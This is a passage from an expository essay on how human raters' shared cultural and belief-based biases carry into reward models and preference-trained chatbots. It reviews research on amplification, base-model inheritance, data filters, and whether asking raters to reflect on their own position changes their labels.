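Suppose the company asks raters to choose the more helpful and polite of two replies. Its guideline doesn't define "polite", so each rater has to rely on his own schemata. Martin sees the blunt reply beside a softer one: "I'm afraid that may be the wrong form. Could you possibly send the other one?" He chooses the softer one. The company stores the user's question, both replies and his choice, but not his reason. A longer guideline would leave less to Martin's judgment, but it would pass on the assumptions of whoever wrote it.

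Engineers train the reward model on many thousands of such choices. They commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply gets a score, *s*, and the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The chance is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if A is one point ahead, and 88 percent if A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded choices as closely as possible.

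When the engineers use these scores to train the chatbot, they add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give the ideal result of this step. Each reply's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(s / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The smaller β is, the more the scores change the chatbot. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the choices, which is called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), but this method relies on the same two formulas.

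### What more raters can and cannot remove

Suppose a softened reply and a blunt one are equally good. Unbiased raters would choose each half the time. But if every rater comes from a town like Martin's and judges the softened reply to be 0.5 points better than it is, about 62 percent of them will choose it. With 100 raters, the observed share might easily be 55 or 70 percent. With 10,000, it will almost certainly be within a point or two of 62. Hiring more raters averages out their individual quirks, but it only measures the bias they share more precisely.

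Suppose 80 percent of the raters tilt by 0.5 towards A, while the other 20 percent come from a blunter town and tilt by 1.0 towards B. Raters would still choose A about 55 percent of the time. The table shows what a reward model would learn in each case. It also shows how often a chatbot would give A after training on that reward model, if it originally gave the two replies equally often.

| Raters (illustration) | Share choosing A | Learned score gap | Chatbot gives A, β = 0.5 | Chatbot gives A, β = 0.1 |
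|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| All tilt 0.5 towards A | 62% | 0.50 | 73% | 99% |
| 80% tilt 0.5 towards A, 20% tilt 1.0 towards B | 55% | 0.21 | 60% | 89% |

The minority narrowed the gap, but the reward model does not record that a fifth of the raters wanted the opposite and felt more strongly about it. It would have learned the same scores if everybody had leaned slightly towards A. With a weak penalty, a chatbot trained on a vote of 55 to 45 can give the softened reply nearly nine times in ten.

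Ferrara and colleagues found a similar amplification when they planted a bias. They signed pairs of chatbot answers with first names that signal a gender and a race, then had 60 simulated annotators vote on the pairs. An annotator with the average bias towards a favoured trait would pick the answer signed with that trait about 73 percent of the time if the answers were otherwise equal. After ordinary DPO, a model that had previously used favoured and other names equally often signed its answers with a favoured name with a probability of 0.96. These annotators were simulated, but a model trained with DPO also learned a preference for longer answers from the votes of 227 real annotators.

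They also prove that votes cannot distinguish a tilt shared by all raters from real quality. If we subtract 0.5 from every rater's tilt towards softened replies and add 0.5 to the quality of those replies, the formula predicts the same votes. We can therefore learn from votes that Martin likes softness more than a colleague does, provided the two have judged enough of the same material, but not how much softness should count towards quality.

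Ferrara and colleagues correct for this by giving each annotator, or the whole group, a separate bias term for a chosen trait. The correction removed 81 to 95 percent of the planted shift, but only about half of the lengthening that real annotators caused. Someone must also name the trait in advance and decide how often a fair model would show it. When the researchers named only one of two planted traits, the other stayed in the model. People from Martin's town might think to name length or gendered names, but they probably wouldn't name softness, because they see it as ordinary politeness.

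Some biases that raters share may have little to do with where they grew up. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour text to which the original model already assigns a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Even a reward model that captured their preferences perfectly would therefore favour conventional answers, and collecting more preferences would not change this.

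Reward models can also have distortions of their own. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them and found biases towards confident wording and towards agreeing with the user. The developers of some newer reward models had curated the training data to stop the models rewarding long answers. These models penalised length instead, and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Martin would overcorrect in the same way if he resolved to believe every tenant who looked at the table.

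### Whether ratings follow background and belief

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured real shared tilts, unlike the hypothetical or planted ones discussed so far, in Americans who rated how offensive and how racist they found social media posts. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post, which is closer to how companies collect labels.

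The more strongly raters endorsed racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists, the less racist they found posts that were prejudiced against Black people. The correlation was −0.57, so the belief scores account for about a third of the variation between raters. Raters who thought hate speech does serious harm found the same posts more racist, with a correlation of 0.53.

The results were weaker for harmless posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. In the larger group of raters, racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with rating these posts as racist. In the study with more posts, conservative raters found them somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. The researchers had expected white raters to find the posts more offensive than Black raters did, but they found no significant difference. Only about 13 percent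 of the 641 raters were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. Still, a company that recruits raters by race may not get the beliefs it assumes will come with it.

Raters who valued tradition and obedience to elders were more offended by swearing, with a correlation of 0.25. This finding is the closest to Martin's trouble with blunt replies, since swearing and bluntness both break rules of manners that adults teach children. But the questionnaires measured raters' adult beliefs, not how they acquired them. The results show that ratings correlate with beliefs, and upbringing is only one plausible source of those beliefs.

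The raters also gave their own impressions rather than applying a definition. A detailed definition might have narrowed their differences, though Sap and colleagues note that researchers have found bias against African American English even in some datasets whose annotators had one.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Men rated the replies as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did.

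People within these groups also disagreed a lot. Each group's agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A man and a woman may therefore disagree about a reply for reasons unrelated to gender, and Martin's age, sex and politics would not be enough to predict his ratings well.

The same caution applies to countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed people in five countries and found that preferences varied widely within each. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models on preferences grouped by country, but warns that national averages can hide minorities. Its data are entirely in English, so they may tell us little about what people prefer in their own language. Bluntness in particular may sound different in a language someone learned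 at school.

### Whether trained models reproduce the differences

Differences between raters affect users only if they carry over into the trained model. To test whether they do, Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, for each of seven base models. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's, by 3.5 percentage points. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and those trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'.

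Liberals and white participants gave lower marks for emotional awareness, so their ratings may have set a higher standard for the models. The differences were consistent but small. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring. Its scores matched those of human experts 85 percent of the time, but other people's feedback had shaped that model too, so its scores may reflect one group's idea of emotional awareness more than another's.

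How engineers combined the ratings made a larger difference. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's verdict and 0.039 for training only on replies that all raters agreed about. Keeping every rating gives the model more data, which could explain part of its advantage. But averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229, even though it leaves one label per reply, as majority voting does. Unlike a majority vote, an average reflects strong objections from a few raters.

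Sap and colleagues looked for the same link in Perspective API, a commercial product that scores text for toxicity. For posts prejudiced against Black people, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings given by people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings given by people low in such beliefs (0.17). The difference just missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues called this a pilot study. The people whose ratings they used had not labelled Perspective's training data, so even a clear match would not prove that similar people had.

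This problem is worse in comparisons between chatbots and whole cultures. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 21 models answered mostly in line with secular values and self-expression, whatever the language, though some gave more traditional answers in Hindi. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports that five of eight models came closest to the United States on measures of national culture when not prompted to adopt a culture. But GPT-4, an American model, was close to Iran rather than the United States.

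A close match may also be an artefact of the measurement. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained in Poland matched Chinese survey answers better than Slovak ones. The paper's explanation is that Slovak and American answers were spread widely, which is hard for language models to reproduce, while Chinese answers were easier to match. So the result does not show that the Polish model had acquired Chinese values.

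Studying the reward model itself removes one step between the raters and the result. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score the possible answers to opinion survey questions, and compared the scores with how 60 groups of Americans had answered. How closely the scores matched people's answers depended mainly on the model. But when the groups were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The ranking of income groups was especially consistent across models, while the ranking by citizenship showed almost no agreement.

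Elle could not steer the scores towards a chosen group by describing that group in the prompt. If the same is true of other reward models, a company can't expect to correct a bias in the scores by describing its users in the prompt. But the study does not show that the raters caused the bias, because it could have come from what the model learned before it was trained on any ratings.

### What a reward model inherits from its base model

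Engineers usually build a reward model by taking a language model that has already learned to predict text, called the base model, and training it further on raters' preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the base model still affects the reward model's scores after this training.

The researchers examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. They gave each one prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every item in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Half of the 54 versions of the prompt asked about the best thing and half about the worst. The researchers then looked at how highly each model ranked words that psychologists had already classified as agency or communion words. Agency words concern individual goals,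 like "success" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, like "love" and "friends".

When scoring answers for the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring answers included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. An earlier comparison used two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to "Freedom".

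Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the base models assigned to these words before any reward training, even in versions that had only learned to predict text. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" and Gemma more towards "Love". The gap generally grew with model size.

To find out how much of the gap feedback could remove, they trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. More data shrank it further, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 preferences,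 but their training method deliberately preserves part of the base model, which may have preserved the bias too.

These experiments used small models, one-word answers and only two kinds of value. The results show that the starting point matters, but not that either base model is wrong, since neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake. They also can't show what Llama and Gemma have in common. If both had learned from the web that polite people soften everything, comparing them would not reveal it, and neither would comparing Martin with his neighbours.

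Even perfectly fair raters would therefore leave some inherited assumptions in place. Suppose every rater fairly judges the blunt and softened replies equally good, and the reward model learns this exactly. Both replies then get the same score, and training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the base model gave the softened reply four times as often as the blunt one, because the people who wrote its training text tended to soften things, the trained chatbot will too. The raters could change this ratio only by favouring blunt replies that they judge to be no better. In practice, the reward model may not learn equal scores, because it started from a base model with its own biases.

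Christian and colleagues traced those leanings to the base models, but not to particular texts in the training data, so it would be premature to blame a particular culture. Still, most of the training text came from people who had absorbed assumptions about politeness and success long before they wrote it.

### What developers remove before training

People also decide what to leave out of a base model's training data. Before training, developers usually run web text through filters that remove hateful, sexual or otherwise unwanted material. Many later add guardrails, which check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people use it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) audited four filters and three guardrails on English sentences from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

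The table shows how often four of these systems flagged sentences that mentioned different groups. The Shutterstock filter is a list of sexual words, and the other three systems are guardrails.

| System (Stranisci and colleagues) | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
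| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The researchers calculated these rates only for sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the rates for the web as a whole would be much lower. The gaps may also partly reflect what the sentences were about. If women appear in more sexual advertisements than men do, a list of sexual words will flag more sentences about women, even if it flags similar sentences about men and women equally often. But a word list flags words regardless of context, so it also removes sex education and people's accounts of their own lives.

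The pattern varied between systems. Shutterstock's list flagged 99 percent of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, but two filters that rely on trained classifiers flagged 8 percent and 0.4 percent. HateBase, a list of slurs, flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people because it contains no slurs against transgender people. That omission would let abuse of transgender people into the training data. Shutterstock's list may remove what transgender people write about themselves.

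Such removals can deprive a model of concepts as well as facts. If Dana's neighbours had written about dripping on a forum with a lot of swearing, a filter might have removed the forum, and the chatbot would have had little chance to learn the word. Raters who had never heard the word would not notice that it was missing from the replies.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of those the guardrails flagged. One such sentence was about a Black woman who sang frankly about sex in the early 1970s. The researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how often people would overrule a filter in ordinary use. After correcting for chance, the students agreed with each other only moderately.

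Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish how often their filters flag each group, and that they examine their own assumptions when defining categories of harm and choosing whom to hire to label examples. They admit that their two annotators cannot represent how judgements of harm vary between cultures. Both were undergraduates on the same internship, so their agreement would have hidden any blind spot they shared.

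## Asking raters to reflect on their own position

The two students who judged the filters had no particular reason to look for a blind spot they shared, but a company could give its raters a reason to look. Suppose Martin's employer wants his upbringing to have less influence on his rating of the blunt reply about the wrong form. It could tell him something he doesn't know, such as that people in some places talk like this to be helpful. It could warn him that raters' habits affect their ratings and ask him to be careful. Or it could ask him to describe how people talked where he grew up and to consider how that affects what sounds rude to him.

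Martin learns from the fact which way he is likely to be wrong, but from the warning only that he might be. If he examines his background, he has to work out for himself whether he is wrong and in which direction, using judgement that the same background formed. Researchers have tried all three approaches, mostly with people who label offensive or hateful text.

### Giving raters a fact they lack

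Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets often used to train hate speech detectors. Crowd workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one collection and 100,000 in the other. A program used each tweet's words to estimate the probability that it was in African American English. That probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

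Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged 46 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in English more typical of white Americans. The one trained on the larger collection also made the opposite mistake, classifying 30.5 percent of the white-aligned tweets that workers had objected to or marked as spam as harmless, but only 4.2 percent of such tweets in African American English. Calling these differences bias assumes that neither dialect's tweets are more offensive on average, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge.

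They then ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to treat dialect as a sign of the author's race. The researchers encouraged a third group to consider the author's likely race directly. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" about tweets in African American English.

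| What workers considered (Sap and colleagues) | Could offend somebody | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Its dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

A fall of 9 to 12 percentage points is large for a few extra lines of instructions, though the smaller fall in the last column, for workers who saw the dialect, was not statistically significant. But the researchers deliberately included tweets that earlier workers had called abusive or hateful, and they report the fall for all tweets in African American English together. Workers may have learned to recognise harmless tweets, or may have over-corrected by giving every author the benefit of the doubt. Three quarters of the workers who gave their race were white, and Sap and colleagues note that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may adjust their answers. The instructions also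 combined a fact about the tweet with a hint about race, so we can't tell from the experiment what effect the fact alone would have had.

Some of the same researchers later found that raters' racist beliefs hardly correlated with how racist they thought posts in this dialect were. That fits the idea that many raters misjudge the posts because they don't know the dialect. If so, telling them about the dialect should help more than asking them to look for hostility in themselves.

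Knowing a fact about one dialect doesn't help a rater judge a post about disabled people, so *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested a separate explanation for each post. It asked 454 crowd workers to act as content moderators and judge 30 posts. Ten were easy to judge, ten were subtly prejudiced, and ten only looked prejudiced, for instance because they contained swearing. Some workers were given explanations written by the researchers, which named the group a post targeted and the stereotype it implied, or said why the post was harmless. These workers were right 7.2 percentage points more often than workers without explanations on the subtly prejudiced posts, and 7.7 points more often on the posts that only looked prejudiced.

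Workers did better on both the prejudiced and the harmless posts, which did not happen in the tweet experiment. If they had merely become stricter, they would have done better on the prejudiced posts but worse on the harmless ones.

Explanations written by the language model GPT-3.5 helped less, adding 2.4 points on the subtly prejudiced posts. Some were wrong. In one case the model explained a prejudiced post as harmless, and only 39.8 percent of workers who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 percent of those who had no explanation.

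Zhang and colleagues also decided which answers were correct, so the gain partly measures how readily workers accepted the researchers' reading. This seems acceptable for a post that relies on a recognisable stereotype about transgender people, but it would be more troubling for judgments of politeness. If the company explained to Martin that the blunt reply was clear and not rude, he might rate it as the company wished, but his rating would then reflect the company's manners instead of his town's.

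The workers also had their explanations beside them for all 30 posts. Nobody tested whether they judged later posts better without help, so the experiment shows an override at most.

### Warning raters about their opinions

Zhang and colleagues gave other workers only the name of the group a post might target. These workers took about four seconds longer per post than those with no help, roughly the same increase as for workers given a full explanation. More of them found the task mentally demanding (56 percent, against 41 percent of those with full explanations), and the researchers concluded that the name alone could mislead people without making them more accurate. A general warning about bias may have the same drawback, because it raises a concern without giving people a way to resolve it.

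To give Martin a better warning, somebody would have to measure his bias. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju proposed a way to do this in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*. Workers label the wording of statements about ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, as biased or neutral. Each topic has two statements for each side. The workers then say how strongly they agree with a main claim on each topic, for example that abortion should be legal. The researchers expected people to see statements they agreed with as more neutral.

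Suppose Martin has an opinion on all ten topics. He labels 16 of the 20 statements on his own side as neutral, but only 10 of the 20 on the other side, although the wording is equally slanted. He is 30 percentage points more likely to call a statement neutral when he agrees with it. If someone told him this, he would know which way he leans and roughly how far.

Hube and colleagues listed making workers aware of their biases as a possible remedy, along with balancing workers of different opinions and giving less weight to strongly biased ones. They then tested reminders and personal nudges in a 2019 study. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) cites that study's finding that workers with strong opinions produced biased labels, and *Demographic Biases of Crowd Workers in Key Opinion Leaders Finding* (2021) calls the study's approach to reducing the bias promising.

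Even if reminders work there, the task suits them unusually well. The workers had a guideline for neutral wording, with examples, so someone who noticed that he agreed with a statement could put his opinion aside and check the words against the guideline. Martin has no such definition of politeness, so he would have no basis for his ratings if he put his own sense of politeness aside.

In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues give task designers more of the responsibility for preventing these biases. They go unnoticed unless somebody checks for them, so designers should make sure that their tasks don't trigger them.

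### Having raters examine their background

All these remedies treat the rater's own view as something that gets in the way of a correct label. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, reject that assumption for questions of value, such as whether a text is fair. They think raters always judge such questions from a particular position, and that a company should find out what it is. They adapted an exercise that social scientists use to examine themselves, and gave it to 30 crowd workers in three tiers:

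1. The workers named their ethnicity, gender and ability.
2. They noted how each of these had helped or harmed them, for instance at work or in their education.
3. They rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, then reread each text, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with parts of their own identity and explained the connection.

A job advertisement for an assistant to senior managers required native English and encouraged women to apply because of their supposed talent for multitasking. One worker first called it "very fair". When she reread it, she noticed that it would exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly.

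That is a real correction, but it may have come too late to affect the data, because she had already given her rating when she started rereading in detail. An engineer who kept only the ratings would still train a model on "very fair", so a company that wants to benefit from such second thoughts has to ask for the rating again.

Other workers described the limits of what they knew. A white man said he sometimes found it hard to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities, and a Black woman wrote that she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people. Arzberger and colleagues call this humility. It is close to what Fricker wants from a hearer, because people who know where their judgement is weak can take more care there or ask somebody else.

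But people can also be wrong about which part of their background is influencing their judgement. One woman objected that an advertisement for luxury products would make people on low incomes feel excluded, then tagged the passage with her gender. The ready-made tags included class, age, religion and native language, but not where someone grew up. Workers could add their own tags, but Martin might well tag the blunt reply "gender" or "age" because those were on the screen, and never think of his home town.

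The study had no control group, so the woman who noticed the demand for native English might have noticed it just by rereading the advertisement. The researchers also did not measure whether the exercise made anyone less biased. They wanted to learn how raters reason when asked to reflect, and they think removing subjectivity from such ratings is neither possible nor desirable. Their results show that some raters can describe their own limits and change their minds, but not how many would or whether their ratings would improve.

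### What the exercise costs raters

Five of the workers also gave interviews of about an hour. A man of white and Black Caribbean descent said that remembering parts of his childhood could be "a little bit emotional". A white woman felt guilty when she thought about the advantages her skin colour had given her. Another woman was uncomfortable giving such personal information until she heard that Prolific, the website that recruited her, would not pass it on.

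Her worry was reasonable. Arzberger and colleagues warn that a combination of details can identify someone even under a pseudonym. A company that stores a rater's ethnicity, disability and childhood memories beside each label also has much more to lose in a data breach than one that stores only the label.

Some workers disengaged without quitting the exercise. One man explained a highlighted passage with one word, "Women". Arzberger and colleagues read such answers as a decision to stop putting in emotional or mental effort. But a worker in a hurry might have written the same thing, and most crowd workers have good reason to hurry. These workers spent 32 minutes on average, at £9 an hour, so the ratings and reflections on two short texts cost about £4.80 per person. Part of that pays for the first two tiers, which a rater might need to do only once.

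The exercise is probably more upsetting for some raters than for others. The raters whose experience a company most wants to hear about may have the worst memories to go through, and they earn the same hourly rate as everyone else. Martin, who mainly remembers that people at home were polite, could do the exercise without any distress.

### A test with a control group

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) compared raters who reflected on their background with raters who didn't. They wanted to know whether positionality, the social position and experience from which a person judges, affects ratings more when raters have just thought about it. Of the 104 raters, all living in Canada or the United States, 60 completed the reflection procedure, called AXLE, before rating anything.

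A rater assigned to the topic of immigration, for example, first read a short story about a town meeting over housing for undocumented migrants. She then answered questions from a chatbot, which based each question on her last answer and ended the conversation after five turns. The researchers had told the chatbot to steer towards seven subjects, including class, language and where she grew up, without naming them. A language model turned the conversation into a first-person account of at least 120 words, which she could read before starting work and reopen during it.

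The 44 raters in the control group skipped the story, the chatbot and the account. Everyone then rated ten posts on one topic, from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), and gave reasons in at least 50 words. The researchers had designed the 30 posts so that people with different experience would read them differently. One reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the effects would probably be smaller on ordinary posts.

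| Measure (Munir and colleagues) | With AXLE | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm rating, 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Felt relevance of own identity, 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Mean entropy per post, in bits | 2.05 | 1.88 |
| Agreement between raters | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Reasons drawing on the rater's own position | 50.8% | 20.8% |
| Reasons relying on the wording alone | 12.5% | 40.8% |
| Reasons acknowledging several readings | 16.7% | 16.7% |

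Entropy measures how evenly the raters spread their answers over the scale. If a share p of them chooses an answer, that answer contributes −p × log₂ p, and the post's entropy is the sum of these contributions. If all ten raters of a post call it "ambiguous", the entropy is 0 bits. If five call it "ambiguous" and five "likely harmful", it is 1 bit. If two choose each of the five answers, it is 2.32 bits, the maximum. An even split over about 3.7 answers would give an entropy of 1.88, and one over about 4.1 would give 2.05, so the control raters were already very divided.

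The difference in group size should account for about 0.02 bits of the 0.17-bit increase. On the immigration posts, 36 raters had used AXLE and only 20 had not. In a small group, some answers go unused by chance, which lowers the entropy.

Unlike entropy, the agreement score gives more weight to disagreements between answers that are further apart. A score of 0 is what chance would produce. The score fell from 0.103 to 0.001 on the posts about religion and from 0.130 to 0.031 on those about gender and sexuality, but rose slightly on immigration, from 0.082 to 0.096. More than half of the raters were in the immigration part, which was also a pilot during which the researchers were still adjusting the procedure.

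Munir and colleagues regard lower agreement as a success because they want labels to record how differently people read a post, though a company that trains raters to apply one definition would see it as a failure. If raters agree only because they all learned the same manners, something that makes them disagree might reveal an inherited assumption they would otherwise take for the truth.

The raters' disagreement did not always increase, though. On posts purely about religion, the mean harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the entropy stayed about the same, so the raters shifted together. On posts purely about gender, the mean hardly changed (2.94 against 2.88), but the entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 because some raters became stricter and others more lenient. The shift on religion may have corrected a shared bias or introduced a new one, and we cannot tell which from the ratings alone.

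### More personal reasons, but no more doubt

The researchers also analysed ten reasons from each of 24 raters. Raters who had reflected relied on their own experience, group or familiarity with such talk in about half of their reasons, compared with a fifth in the control group. But each group acknowledged that a post could have several readings in 20 of its 120 reasons. The raters who had reflected also committed to a single reading at least as often as the control group, in 70.8 percent of reasons against 64.2 percent.

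This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that reflection will correct an inherited assumption. Fricker's hearer examines her background to find out where it may be misleading her, but these raters mostly used theirs as evidence for their views. For example, Martin might first write that the blunt reply is rude because it has no "please" in it. After a conversation about his childhood, he might be more aware of his upbringing but no less sure of what it taught him, and write that he knows rudeness when he hears it because he comes from a town where people take care not to hurt each other.

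The share of reasons that mentioned the rater's culture or where they grew up rose most, from 4.2 to 25.8 percent. Raters whom the researchers had not chosen for direct experience of a topic changed most. They drew on their background in 10 percent of their reasons without AXLE and 48.3 percent with it, often using a part of it other than the one that seemed most relevant to the topic. Some of those judging posts about gender, for example, wrote about class or their regional upbringing.

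Several raters had never encountered a particular kind of hostile talk and gave this as a reason to think a harmless reading was correct. The white man in Arzberger's study treated a similar lack of experience as a reason to doubt his own judgement. Both men and women can reflect sincerely on what they have not experienced and reach opposite conclusions about how far to trust themselves.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Arzberger and colleagues report examples of humility without counting how common it was, and they could have found plenty even if only a sixth of the reasons acknowledged other readings. Their exercise also asked people directly how their identity had shaped a judgement, while the AXLE chatbot asked people about their lives. Telling a chatbot what they have been through may make people feel more like experts.

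The identical percentages should not carry too much weight either, because with only 12 raters in each group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points. The control raters were also somewhat encouraged to reflect, since the form on which everyone wrote their reasons included a prompt to mention any part of their identity or experience that had affected their reading. The comparison therefore shows what a long conversation added to this short prompt, which may already have made some raters more humble.

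Munir and colleagues did include a step that might work better. After the ratings, people in both groups saw up to three other raters' labels and reasons for posts they had disagreed about, and wrote about what in their own background might explain the difference. In a sample of 12 people from each group, eight of those who had used AXLE explained the disagreement by their own position, compared with five of those who had not used it. One immigrant, who had relied on familiarity with such talk throughout, attributed their readings to education rather than immigration. Other people's disagreement gives raters evidence that reflection alone cannot, but in this study they saw it only after they had finished labelling.

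### What else could have moved the ratings

Raters who spend ten minutes discussing their lives before judging posts about migrants can guess what the study is about. They may then look harder for harm because they think the researchers want them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. Munir and colleagues admit that this could explain the higher harm ratings. Their main evidence against it is that entropy, which measures disagreement among raters, rose. They argue that it should have fallen if raters had all followed the same hint.

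That argument works only if nearly everyone responds to the hint. Suppose ten raters would all have called a post "ambiguous", giving an entropy of 0. If five of them sense that the researchers want more concern and switch to "likely harmful", while the others don't notice or don't care, the entropy rises to 1 bit. A hint that influences some raters more than others can therefore spread ratings out, just as new insight can.

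The story that raters read before the conversation might also explain why their ratings of harm rose. The story about religion described hostile reviews and a boycott of a bakery that had celebrated a minority's holiday, and ratings rose most on the posts about religion. Reading about the boycott might have been enough to make raters stricter. The control group did nothing in place of the story or the conversation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of thinking about oneself from the effect of thinking about hostility to minorities. It would have helped to give control raters the same story and an equally long chat about an unrelated topic, such as their favourite films.

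A language model also wrote the account that raters kept beside them. Five of the 12 accounts that the researchers checked included at least one claim or emphasis that the conversation did not support. Six of the conversations had produced mostly short, general answers, which gave the model little information. If Martin typed that people at home were careful how they put things, the model might write that he remembered a warm community where everyone valued kindness. He could approve this without much thought, because it is flattering, and then judge blunt replies by it. Human feedback had very likely already shaped the model, so it could present other raters' assumptions as his own memories.

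The account does not seem to have influenced all of the raters' reasons. Forty-four percent had no detectable connection to it, and raters relied on their own position in only 30 percent of those, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. Two raters ended all ten of their reasons with the same sentence from or about their story, which looks more like compliance than reflection.

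Each rater took part once, and nobody retested them later. The brief exercises that lowered students' scores on implicit tests lost almost all their effect within days, and a rater may likewise go back to her usual reading once the account is no longer on the screen. Munir and colleagues suggest that a company could hold one conversation per rater and reuse the account for hundreds of posts, though any mistake in the account would then be repeated too. They estimate that raters would make up the extra time after about 48 posts, but this relies on a small gain in speed that was not statistically significant.

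Reflecting was also emotionally hard for their raters. Several described discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status to the chatbot. The researchers limited the length of the conversation and did not press people who gave thin answers on sensitive subjects. The researchers also point out that anyone with a tool that reliably shifts judgements of harm could use it to produce the labels they want.

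### From reflection to a trained model

None of these experiments tested whether raters' reflection affected a model trained on their labels. Sap and colleagues came closest. They showed that classifiers reproduced a bias in existing labels, and that extra information changed how workers labelled tweets, but they didn't train a classifier on the changed labels. Zhang, Arzberger and Munir, with their colleagues, studied only the raters.

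The missing step matters because raters' reflection may not change what the model learns. If Martin writes a thoughtful paragraph about his home town and still chooses the softened reply, a reward model trained only on choices learns what it would have learned without the paragraph. If reflection makes half the raters stricter and the other half more lenient, as it may have done with the posts about gender, averaging their ratings removes most of the change. And if reflection raises everyone's ratings together, the model will learn the new bias as readily as the old one.

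A company could test this by randomly assigning raters to be told a fact about blunt speech, to discuss their upbringing, or to have an equally long conversation about something else. Engineers would then train copies of the same model on each group's choices, repeating the training several times because runs vary. Users from blunt and soft-spoken towns who had not rated anything could judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. A month later, the company could ask the raters to judge new replies without a reminder, to see whether Martin still chose the softer one.

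## Rater protocols that do not depend on self-scrutiny

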